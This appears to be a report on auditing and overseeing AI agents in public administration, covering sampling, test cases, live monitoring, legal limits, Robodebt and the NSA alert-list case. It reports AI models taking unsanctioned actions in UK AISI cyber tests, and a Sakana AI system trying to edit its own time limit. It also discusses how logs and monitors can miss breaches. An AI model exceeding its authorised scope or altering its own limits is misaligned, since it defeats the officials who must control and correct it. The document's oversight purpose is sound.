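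A sample of 2,995 entries can show that out-of-scope actions occurred, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If reviewers who make no mistakes find none in the sample, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of actions were out of scope, which could still mean nearly 200 in the month. If they find three, the best estimate is about 200, but sampling chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 590.

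Random samples are least likely to catch a serious act that happened only once. If the agent wrongly cut off one seriously ill claimant, a random sample of 2,995 of the 200,000 entries would have about a 1.5% chance of including hers. The auditor would have to read 190,000 entries to have a 95% chance. It makes more sense to read every entry in the small groups where serious harm is possible, and sample the rest. If 400 payments a month fall after a letter, one reviewer could read all 400 entries in about 33 hours.

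Some misconduct is invisible in single log entries. The agent might check people with foreign surnames twice as often as everyone else, and every letter it sends could still be correct. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare how often the agent checks each group across the whole log.

A good result can also mislead reviewers. Researchers in the biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds, then averaged those results across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, so a check of the answer alone would have passed it. When the team looked at the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically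 wrong."

In the same way, the benefits agent could compare the wrong months and still write to someone who had under-declared her income. A reviewer who checks only whether she deserved the letter would miss the error, and the agent would make the same mistake with the next claimant. The fruit-fly case shows that a correct outcome is weak evidence of a correct procedure, though it comes from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't measure how often reviewers miss such failures.

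### Cases with known answers

The log contains only situations that have already arisen. To learn how the agent would handle others, the auditor can invent claims and decide in advance what it should do with each. One claimant has a difference of £49, just under the limit for a letter. Another has a guardian, so the agent should leave her claim alone. A third has a stranger's earnings on his tax record. A fourth writes back asking the agent to suspend the claim, which it has no power to do.

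Testing before deployment lets the agency find failures before they affect anyone's payments. It is especially useful for serious but rare acts, which a random sample would almost certainly miss, because the auditor can create a thousand situations likely to lead the agent to stop a payment instead of waiting for one to occur. The results also give a baseline for judging later versions. Because the auditor knows the right answers, she can use the same cases to measure how many breaches her screen and her reviewers catch.

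A few successful tests prove little about rare failures. An agent that goes out of scope in 0.1% of cases has about a 90% chance of passing all of 100 tests. By the same sampling formula, the auditor would need 2,995 clean tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% on cases like those she tested. Software can run that many overnight if someone has written enough different cases.

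The vendor must not see the test cases beforehand. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that developers who build and check a model on the same data will probably get inflated results, and that the model will then do worse on new data. The auditor should also use the instructions that caseworkers really type, including the careless ones. A supervisor in the biology laboratory worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent little to work out.

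Even a good set of tests misses situations its designers didn't imagine, and an agent may behave differently with invented claims that don't resemble real ones. Tests therefore can't replace the other searches once the agent is in use.

### Models that left their authorised scope in 2026

The 0.1% rate is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic clear. Nobody has published a rate for an agent that corresponds with benefit claimants. The closest public evidence comes from tests of hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to get around the rules in some runs. The share of such runs ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

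In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

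These are percentages of runs, and a run can contain many actions. An agent that takes 200 actions in a run and goes out of scope in 0.1% of them would do so at least once in about 18% of runs. The rates also come from tasks that reward finding a way past obstacles, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent that compares incomes would go out of scope. But they show that setting limits is not enough to keep a capable model within them.

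An incident in July shows how hard it can be to say what an AI system was allowed to do. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during one of the AI Security Institute's tests. The institute had meant to confine the agents to a simulated network, but it also gave them internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, which the institute lists as a possible contributing cause. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that the institute also saw problems with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

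An auditor testing the benefits agent could run into the same argument. If the agent telephones a claimant when its instructions mentioned only letters, the vendor may say that nobody prohibited calls. The auditor should therefore test the agent both with and without the mandate's limits spelled out in its instructions. If the agent exceeds the limits even when they are spelled out, it is breaking rules it was given. Failures that occur only when the limits are left out show what the agent assumes without them, and the agency may be able to fix those failures by rewriting the instructions.

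### Steering the agent and watching it work

The searches described so far find most breaches in live use after the harm has begun. Passi and Singh also studied how people can act earlier, by limiting and instructing an agent before it starts (steering) and by watching it while it works.

Steering includes restricting the agent's permissions, its budget and the actions it can take without approval. If the benefits agent's account can't write to the payments database, the agent can't suspend a payment directly. The agency also has to prevent the agent from changing these limits. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system that automates research, with a time limit on each experiment. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster.

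Steering also includes telling the agent how to do the task, and the laboratory had trouble deciding how much detail to give. A short prompt left the agent to guess at the method, but scientists had to put so much into a long one that delegating saved them little work. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. For the benefits agency, longer instructions would probably be worth the money where a mistake could stop someone's payments. They would also give an auditor a clearer standard for judging the agent's conduct.

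Passi and Singh consider live monitoring even harder than auditing afterwards, because the person watching has just as much information to understand and must do so before the agent moves on. Vendors can easily provide a scrolling list of the agent's actions, but it helps little. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that reveal a serious problem while someone can still act on it.

One example comes from a laboratory where an agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were moving. A researcher plotted the positions of the front left and front right legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong with the data. He could check this at a glance, without reading the agent's code.

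The benefits agency could display the number of payments that fell after a letter but without an officer's decision, which should always be zero. It could also track the number of letters sent each day, normally about 1,700 if the agent sends 50,000 a month. An officer who sees 4,000 go out in one day should stop the agent and find out why. The agency should set the normal range in advance and record every alert and the officer's response, so that the committee can tell whether anyone was watching. Some agencies may lack even basic monitoring arrangements. Officials on three Pentagon projects in GAO's October 2026 review did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs.

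Monitoring also becomes harder as agents improve, because an officer who sees 999 proper actions for every bad one will tend to stop looking closely. Passi and Singh warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. A committee that questions the responsible officer about a wrongful suspension should therefore ask what his screen showed, how many actions he had to watch, and whether he had the authority to switch the agent off.

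### Guides for public auditors

Audit institutions already have guides that cover much of this work. GAO published an AI accountability framework in June 2021, written for agencies as well as auditors. For each recommended practice, it gives questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony by a GAO director to a House subcommittee, presented it as a framework that agencies can still use. It has 31 practices under four principles:

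- Governance (nine practices) covers goals, responsibilities, staff, risks and compliance with the law.
- Data (eight) covers where the data came from and whether they are reliable, representative and secure.
- Performance (nine) covers tests against stated measures, bias and human supervision.
- Monitoring (five) covers checks after deployment, corrections, and decisions to expand or retire a system.

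Several of GAO's procedures would help with the benefits agent. GAO tells auditors to run test cases through a model, collect records of each version and correction, and check whether the system performs differently for different groups of people. It also tells them to check whether the agency followed its own procedures for human supervision, and to collect assessments of how the work is divided between people and the system. An auditor could use these supervision checks to find out whether officers had time to read what they approved.

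The framework predates the widespread use of AI agents, and parts of it are better suited to a model that returns a score than to one that takes actions. One procedure calls for measuring accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is about 8% for the screen in the example. The auditor would learn a lot about the screen from those measures, but less about an agent that sends a proper letter that sets off a suspension two weeks later.

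The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a guide to auditing machine learning, dated November 2020 by AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). The guide has a catalogue of risks and suggested audits, and a tool that produces questionnaires for a particular case, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof.

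Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) describes some of the risks that the five offices identified. Developers tend to focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may never tell the developers what the model needs to do for them. Agencies that rely on outside firms may take on a model without knowing how to maintain it or keep it within the rules. In the benefits agency, any of these could produce an agent that finds many income differences but does not reliably stay within what it is allowed to do about them.

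The five offices have since worked with Brazil's on a newer catalogue, which the NAO calls a playbook for auditors. It adds checklists for each stage of a system's life, including testing before deployment, control of changes and monitoring in live use. The later stages are becoming more important as European governments move from pilot projects to full-scale use, a shift described in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit institutions. *AI Auditing*, by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, proposes another framework for audit institutions and treats the new problems that generative AI raises separately.

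The guides leave open how much technical skill an audit office needs. The NAO expects auditors to understand the principles of machine learning, common coding languages and the basics of cloud computing. Beckstrom thinks auditors can do part of the work without specialist knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. For example, an auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal, or who will maintain the system once the consultants leave. For the benefits agent, someone who knows the claims rules could read the sampled entries, and a colleague who can query a database could run the automatic checks. They would need to design the test cases together.

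## Deciding whether the mandate was exceeded

An auditor can search the action log and give the committee a list of entries that look wrong. The committee then has to decide whether each entry is an out-of-scope action, a permitted action with a bad result, or a correct step in a programme that the agency had no power to run.

### Six questions in order

Arguments about an incident tend to mix up what happened, who is to blame and what the law allows. A committee can keep them apart by asking six questions in this order:

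1. Which limit applies and, if two sources conflict, which one prevails?
2. What did the system do?
3. Who or what caused it to do that?
4. Did someone with the power to authorise the act do so?
5. Did the act serve the purpose for which the legislature gave the power?
6. How much harm followed?

The first step is to establish the mandate's limit, because that determines which facts matter. When two layers of the mandate conflict, the higher one prevails. If the conflict is between two statutes, lawyers usually follow the later or more specific one.

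Funding an activity seldom changes what a statute allows. Congress kept funding a dam in Tennessee after learning that the dam would destroy the habitat of a protected fish. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this funding did not create an exception to the law protecting the fish. An agency therefore can't prove that its AI system is lawful by pointing to the budget line that funded it.

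Authorisation needs a separate question because an agent's technical permissions don't settle whether it had legal authority to act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under.

Harm comes last in this assessment, even though committees usually hear about it first, because a system can cause great harm while staying within its mandate or exceed its mandate without causing any.

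### Four events at the benefits agency

Suppose four things happen in the AI agent's first year at the benefits agency. It suspends 40 payments. An official orders it to read 600 claimants' bank statements. Its letters are accurate but lead eligible people to drop their claims. A court rules that the agency never had the power to compare declared incomes with tax records.

| Question | Suspended payments | Bank statements | Dropped claims | Court ruling |
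|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The ban on suspending payments | The list of permitted data | No written rule against it | A statute on tax secrecy |
| What the system did | Changed 40 payment records | Opened 600 people's statements | Sent standard letters | Compared incomes as instructed |
| Cause | The agent, an open permission and a vague instruction | The official | Probably the letters | Whoever approved the programme |
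| Authorised? | No | No, because the official lacked the power | Yes | No |
| Authorised purpose? | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful | Can't make up for the missing power |
| Harm | 40 people without money | Loss of privacy | Perhaps thousands without benefits | Depends on what followed each letter |

The ban on suspensions is absolute, so the committee doesn't need to know whether the 40 people deserved to lose their payments. The cause will be harder to establish. Suppose a caseworker typed "resolve the overdue claims", a technician had left the agent's account able to change payments after a test, and the agent chose to suspend the payments. The agency is responsible for all of this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The committee still needs to trace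 the cause to choose a remedy. Removing the permission would prevent another suspension by this route, but the agent might respond to the next vague instruction in some other harmful way.

The agent followed the official's instructions on the bank statements. The official may have a separate power to demand the bank records of a person he reasonably suspects of fraud. The committee should ask whether he had grounds to suspect each of the 600 people. Even if he did, he would have had to examine the statements without the agent, because its mandate limits it to the claim file and the tax record.

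People leave benefits for many reasons, so it takes some statistics to estimate how many dropped their claims because of the letters. Because of the £50 threshold, claimants with a difference of £45 to £50 get no letter and those with a difference of £50 to £55 do, but the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If 2% of the first group and 8% of the second drop their claims within three months, the letters probably caused the gap of six percentage points. If the effect is the same for everyone who gets a letter, 50,000 letters would lead 3,000 people to drop their claims. Some of them will have had no right to the benefit, so an auditor would have to check a sample to estimate how many did.

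The mandate permits all of those letters, but its author failed to foresee their effect. The committee's answer should change if managers saw the figures and kept the wording because it saved money. They would then be using a power meant for checking claims to discourage people from making them.

The court might rule this way because the minister wrote the agent's nine clauses into regulations, while an older statute barred the tax office from sharing its records for this use. Every comparison would then have been unlawful, including those that found real errors.

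### Powers, purposes and discretion

Lawyers call an act beyond a public body's legal power *ultra vires*. To test for this, a reviewer finds the provision that grants the power, lists its conditions and checks whether each one held when the agency acted. If one did not, a court may treat the act as having no legal effect. Exceeding a power is different from making a mistake while using it. An officer who has the power to reduce a payment but misreads a payslip has usually stayed within that power, although the decision is wrong and the claimant can appeal it.

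An agency can also use a power it does have for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield* (1968), Britain's highest court held that a minister must use a discretionary power to promote the policy of the Act that granted it. Under a related rule in European data protection law, an agency that collected personal data for one purpose may generally use it for another only if the person consents, a law allows it, or the two purposes are compatible. To judge compatibility, a reviewer considers how closely the purposes are linked, how the agency obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

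American computer-crime law is narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access. Blycha and colleagues explain that authorised access depends on which parts of a system a person may enter. By that standard, the bank statements would raise no problem if the official was entitled to open them. A committee should therefore ask which legal test an agency is using when it says that access was authorised.

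Another test is whether an official has handed her discretion to the system. When a statute assigns a decision to a particular officer, she may take advice from software, but she generally can't adopt its conclusion without considering the case herself. American courts usually let an agency delegate to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress allows it. It is unclear whether a vendor's AI model would count as staff or as an outsider.

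If an officer approved all 400 reductions that the software recommended in a month, each within ten seconds, the software in effect made the decisions. If she read the files and approved 390, she probably exercised her own judgment. Canada's rules for automated decisions, summarised by Blycha and colleagues, require a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact, but the ten-second approvals would formally satisfy that rule.

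### Whether an automated output is a decision

An Australian tax case raised the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter records a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and in November 2014 his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some figures into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter the computer produced before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, described as including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich paid in full. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

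In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them held that the office had made no decision about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, for those two judges, a decision requires both a mental process and an outward act that expresses its conclusion. The official had sent the letter without making up his mind about the interest, so only the outward act existed.

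Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that people sometimes make decisions without explicit thought and that what they decide can differ from what they intended. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

The ruling could make it harder for people to challenge what AI systems do to them. Australia's main statute on judicial review lets people challenge "decisions", so an agency might argue that there is nothing to review when software stops a payment and no human considers it. The same reasoning could hurt the agency, which would have trouble defending a suspension that nobody had decided on. The case concerned an official who had not meant to decide anything, and the judges did not have to rule on a system built to decide by itself. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article about the case, argues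 for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

A legislature can remove doubt about whether a program's output counts as a decision by passing a clause that treats it as the decision of a named official. Australia's social security law already has one. Such a clause makes the official answerable for the output, but it does not make the output lawful if the agency lacked the power to produce it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with published rules and algorithms and a clear way for people to seek review. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in late 2024.

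### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule-based program that did not learn from data.

The program checked benefits that depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but it used annual pay from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The program spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited her to explain the difference. If she could not show that she had reported correctly, it demanded repayment. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report, published on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the program often averaged pay over the employment period the employer had given, which could be shorter than a year.

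In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A casual shop worker with the same employer all year earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13, she gets no shifts, truthfully reports no income, and receives the full A$500 each fortnight.

annual pay = 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000

average per fortnight = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

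benefit due on that average = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Averaging could also hide a real debt. Suppose another claimant earned A$2,600 in one fortnight, did not report it, and had no other pay that year. She should have received no benefit for that fortnight, but her average would be only A$100 a fortnight, so the program would find no overpayment.

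Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The scheme also made people account for earnings from up to five years earlier, which often required payslips they no longer had. A commentator in LSJ, a legal magazine, said this shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the agency to the recipient.

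The government wanted the savings of about A$1 billion expected from the new proposal, which involved 866,857 interventions. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 income discrepancies for each year. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money, according to Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the program, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Human Services sent a minute on the plan to the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The Royal Commission found that the minute recognised the plan needed a change in the law. Morrison approved further work on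 the plan. In March, the cabinet's budget committee received the proposal as one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The papers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved the proposal.

The program began in mid-2015. By the end of 2016, people were publicly questioning its accuracy and legality, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. The Royal Commission found that Social Services officials failed to mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff. They later supplied it with an incorrect 2017 advice, whose author had come under pressure, and a false explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. They held back the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

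Parliament had even less information. It first encountered the scheme as a savings measure in the budget, and its members could then read the Ombudsman's mistaken conclusion. When a Senate committee later asked for the legal advice, ministers refused, claiming that its release would harm the public interest. The Dutch parliament was in a similar position before it received the tax office's internal memo about childcare benefits.

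Another warning came from the tribunal that heard individual appeals, whose members rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases. The government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing such rulings when they involve significant points of law, and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Legislators might then notice when an agency keeps losing on the same point.

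In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

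Some of those people may have been overpaid, but an average could not prove it. The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for any debt it had raised from averages alone.

The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds. In 2021 the court approved a further settlement of A$112 million (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). Evidence from the Royal Commission then supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they lacked the power or were recklessly indifferent to whether they had it. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a victim's death.

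The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

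Blycha and colleagues report one explanation of the scheme, which is that it had no auditable layer of controls between the policy and its execution. They propose a register that ties each AI agent to a responsible person and a record of that person's authority. Better records would have helped people contest their debts. But officials had already been advised in 2014 that the law might not allow the central calculation, and a perfect log would have shown the program applying that calculation correctly.

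The Royal Commission recommended that each budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and state whether the government's own law office agrees with the advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since put these recommendations into effect. A legislature could require the same information for every AI system that affects people's rights, and ask its own lawyers to check it. The Royal Commission also had doubts about the tax office's transfers of data, and recommended getting legal advice on the whole exchange.

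### Who decides what the law allows

Legal advice on whether a system exceeded its mandate is often inconclusive, and the agency, the courts and the legislature may each claim the right to make the final decision. The agency knows the programme and has to act before anyone sues, but it has an interest in the answer. A court is more independent and hears both sides, but it must wait for a case and may take years to decide it.

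Until 2024, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, partly because judges found the subjects difficult. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted in a discussion of air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026) quotes the remark in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* and thinks the Supreme Court abandoned this approach as part of a move to give authority to institutions whose decisions people can understand and attribute to someone. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the court overturned the precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An agency's view of what its AI system may do could now change more easily after an election, even if Congress has not changed the law.

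Caputo worries that courts will gain control over expert work they can't assess. He proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would check that an agency had audited its AI system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This could work well in disputes over whether the system performs its task properly. It would not help with a case like Robodebt unless the audit covered the agency's legal power, because the program could have passed an audit that checked only whether it divided by 26 correctly.

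The many members of a legislature may have wanted different things from the same law, a point the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made in his 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. This makes it hard for legislators to settle whether the mandate was exceeded, even if they feel they should because they wrote the law.

Suppose three equal groups of legislators had voted on whether the benefits agency should have no AI system, one that sends letters, or one that also suspends payments:

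| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reformers | Letters | Suspensions | No system |
| Cost-cutters | Suspensions | No system | Letters |
| Opponents | No system | Letters | Suspensions |

Two of the three groups prefer letters to suspensions, two prefer suspensions to no system, and two prefer no system to letters. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. The legislature might therefore pass a law that allows only letters because of the order of the votes, and it would be odd to say that the majority intended to rule out everything else.

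Judges and scholars disagree about how much it matters that legislators may vote for the same law with different aims. Some judges think they should look only at the words of the law, since those are all that the members jointly approved. Others look for the problem the law was meant to solve, which members can agree on even when they disagree about details. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues that a legislature can have an intention much as a team does, because its members knowingly vote on a shared plan. His view works best when the law's text sets out the plan. It helps less when members chose vague words such as "detect fraud" because they could not agree on anything more precise.

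Many members of a committee reviewing an old mandate may not have been in office when it was passed, and courts give little weight to what later legislators say an earlier law meant. If the committee believes the agency has misread the law, it can publish its view, but it needs a new statute to make that view binding.

### A committee's finding and a court's ruling

A committee's conclusion that an agency exceeded its mandate is a political finding. The committee can use it to argue for a new law, a smaller budget or a minister's resignation, but the finding does not bind a court or cancel anyone's debt. A court's ruling can do both, though the judge answers only the legal questions in the case and may say nothing about a lawful programme that treats people badly.

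In June 2017, a Senate committee recommended that the government suspend Robodebt until it had corrected the scheme's unfairness, but the government kept it running for more than two years. Lawsuits also took time to produce a ruling. An agency can often avoid a ruling on a whole programme by giving way to the few people who sue. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency withdrew the debt before the judges could decide whether averaging was lawful. Deanna Amato then brought a second case, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

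Official bodies also apply different standards of proof. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to be reasonably satisfied that misconduct was more likely than not. It referred neither of the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Some key admissions in its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. Public-service investigators considered the evidence separately for their own conduct inquiries, according to APSC's *Part A*. A legislative committee usually has no fixed standard of proof, and members may vote along party lines.

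A committee can make its findings more credible by publishing its answers to the six questions separately, with the evidence for each answer and how confident it is in each. For the 40 suspensions, it could state as fact that the agent broke the ban. If it suspected that the agency had no power to compare incomes, it should say so and call for an independent legal opinion, because only a court can settle the point under the existing law. The people who dropped their claims would probably lose in court, but the committee can still report that the agent kept to its mandate, that the letters drove away people the legislature meant to help, and that the mandate needs to change.

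## When the legislature depends on what it is told

A committee can publish the evidence behind each of its findings, but most of that evidence usually comes from the agency under investigation. The agency may have written the summary, chosen the records, kept the log and set up the software that records events. The more of these steps the agency controls, the less the committee can conclude from the evidence.

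### Four degrees of control

Suppose the benefits agency tells a committee that its AI agent did not suspend anyone's payments in November. In each row of the table, the agency has all the control it had in the rows above, plus some more.

| What the agency controls | In the example | What the committee can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | Officials write two pages about the month, but the committee can ask for any record | Whether each statement is true, if someone looks it up |
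| The choice of records | Officials also pick the 50 log entries that the committee sees | That these 50 actions happened, but almost nothing about the others |
| The log | Officials can also change or delete entries | Whether the log agrees with itself and with records elsewhere, such as claimants' bank statements |
| The instruments | Officials also decide which events the software records at all | Only what people outside the agency can see for themselves |

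How records are chosen greatly affects what a committee can conclude from them, even when every record is genuine. If 50 entries picked at random are all within scope, the committee can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the agent's actions were out of scope. If officials picked the 50, nearly all the other actions could have been out of scope. Hand-picked records can still prove a breach, since a single out-of-scope entry is enough.

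An agency that falsifies its log may be caught if someone else has a record of the same event. It is harder to detect when an agency controls what gets recorded in the first place, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the log's numbering. Suppose the monitoring software counts a suspension only when the AI agent writes to the payments database. The software misses every suspension that the agency's older program makes after a letter goes unanswered, and the display reads zero all year. Nobody has altered anything, and the officials who report zero may believe it is correct.

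An AI agent can have some of this control itself, for example when an official asks it to summarise its own work for the month, or when it writes its own log entries. The agency then depends on the agent for information much as the committee depends on the agency, and may pass on a false account in good faith.

### The NSA's alert list

US court papers declassified in 2013 show how an overseer can receive false reports about an automated system for years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was collecting records of phone calls in bulk, including calls between Americans. The records listed which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. The NSA needed approval for the collection from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

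The court first approved the programme in May 2006. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating, so the court allowed an analyst to search the archive with a phone number only if the facts gave a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to particular terrorist groups. Each time the government asked to renew the programme, it had to report how the NSA was applying the rules.

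The NSA also had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, simple matching software, not AI, compared the list with the incoming phone records and notified analysts of any matches. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the list held 17,835 identifiers on 15 January 2009, and only 1,935 of them, about 11%, had met the court's standard. The NSA had been telling the court that the list contained only approved numbers.

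The mistake began when NSA operational staff and lawyers took "archived data" in the court's order to mean only records already in the database that analysts search. On that reading, the program could compare any number with records still arriving. On 25 May 2006, the day after the court issued the order, the staff sent the agency's lawyers draft procedures for the alert list. A lawyer approved them that day and added a reminder that analysts must meet the court's standard before searching the archive.

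In August, another NSA lawyer drafted the first report to the court and wrote that numbers failing the standard did not go on the list. The NSA (2009) later explained, in a review dated 25 June, that this description fitted a similar process in another programme. The lawyer had emailed his draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure that everything was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operational side thought the description was legally correct because the lawyers had already approved the procedures. Nobody corrected the description, and the NSA repeated it in every report until December 2008. The reports also gave the wrong size for the list, because the figure came from a different list.

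On 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list at a briefing at the NSA and noticed that it didn't work the way written reports had described it for more than two years. They emailed the NSA the same day to check that they had understood. The NSA replied on 14 January, and the department told the court the next day.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system. He thought this had probably contributed to the false description.

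### How the court responded

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the explanation about archived data "strains credulity". The NSA decided when and where to store the records, so under its interpretation it could have avoided the court's main safeguard by searching them before archiving them.

The alert list was one of several problems. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. A second automated tool had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006. The NSA discovered this only in February 2009, during a review Alexander had ordered because of the alert list.

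Walton let the NSA continue collecting records because the government insisted that they were vital to national security. But he barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case. The only exception was an imminent threat to someone's life, and the government then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, it had to:

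- finish the review and disclose any further breaches
- swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked
- propose new procedures for oversight
- explain what the programme contributed to national security

He would not accept new software as proof that the problem was solved, because an earlier software change had failed to prevent hundreds more improper searches.

The order put the burden of proof on the government, since NSA analysts lost their normal access until officials could show that they understood the system. The court could do this because its approval expired every few months. However, the evidence for restoring access came largely from the NSA's own review.

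For the review, the NSA's team divided the system into 248 sub-components, compared them with 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. One was a database that the agency's oversight office had not known about and so had never audited. Later checks of its logs found no improper searches. Papers that the Department of Justice (2009) sent to Congress show that three NSA offices were each already supposed to review the programme. Their reviews had concentrated on analysts' searches of the archive, but the alert list ran before the records reached the archive.

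Even the corrected figures kept changing. In February, Alexander told the court that the NSA had passed 2,549 phone identifiers to other agencies as leads. In April, the NSA gave the Senate intelligence committee a figure of 2,476, which it may have counted differently. By June it had settled on 2,883.

### What Congress heard, and when

American law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The NSA's *Keeping Congress Informed* (2004) explained this duty to the agency's staff. The declassified papers let readers compare what the court and the committees heard in 2009.

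| Date | Event |
|---|---|
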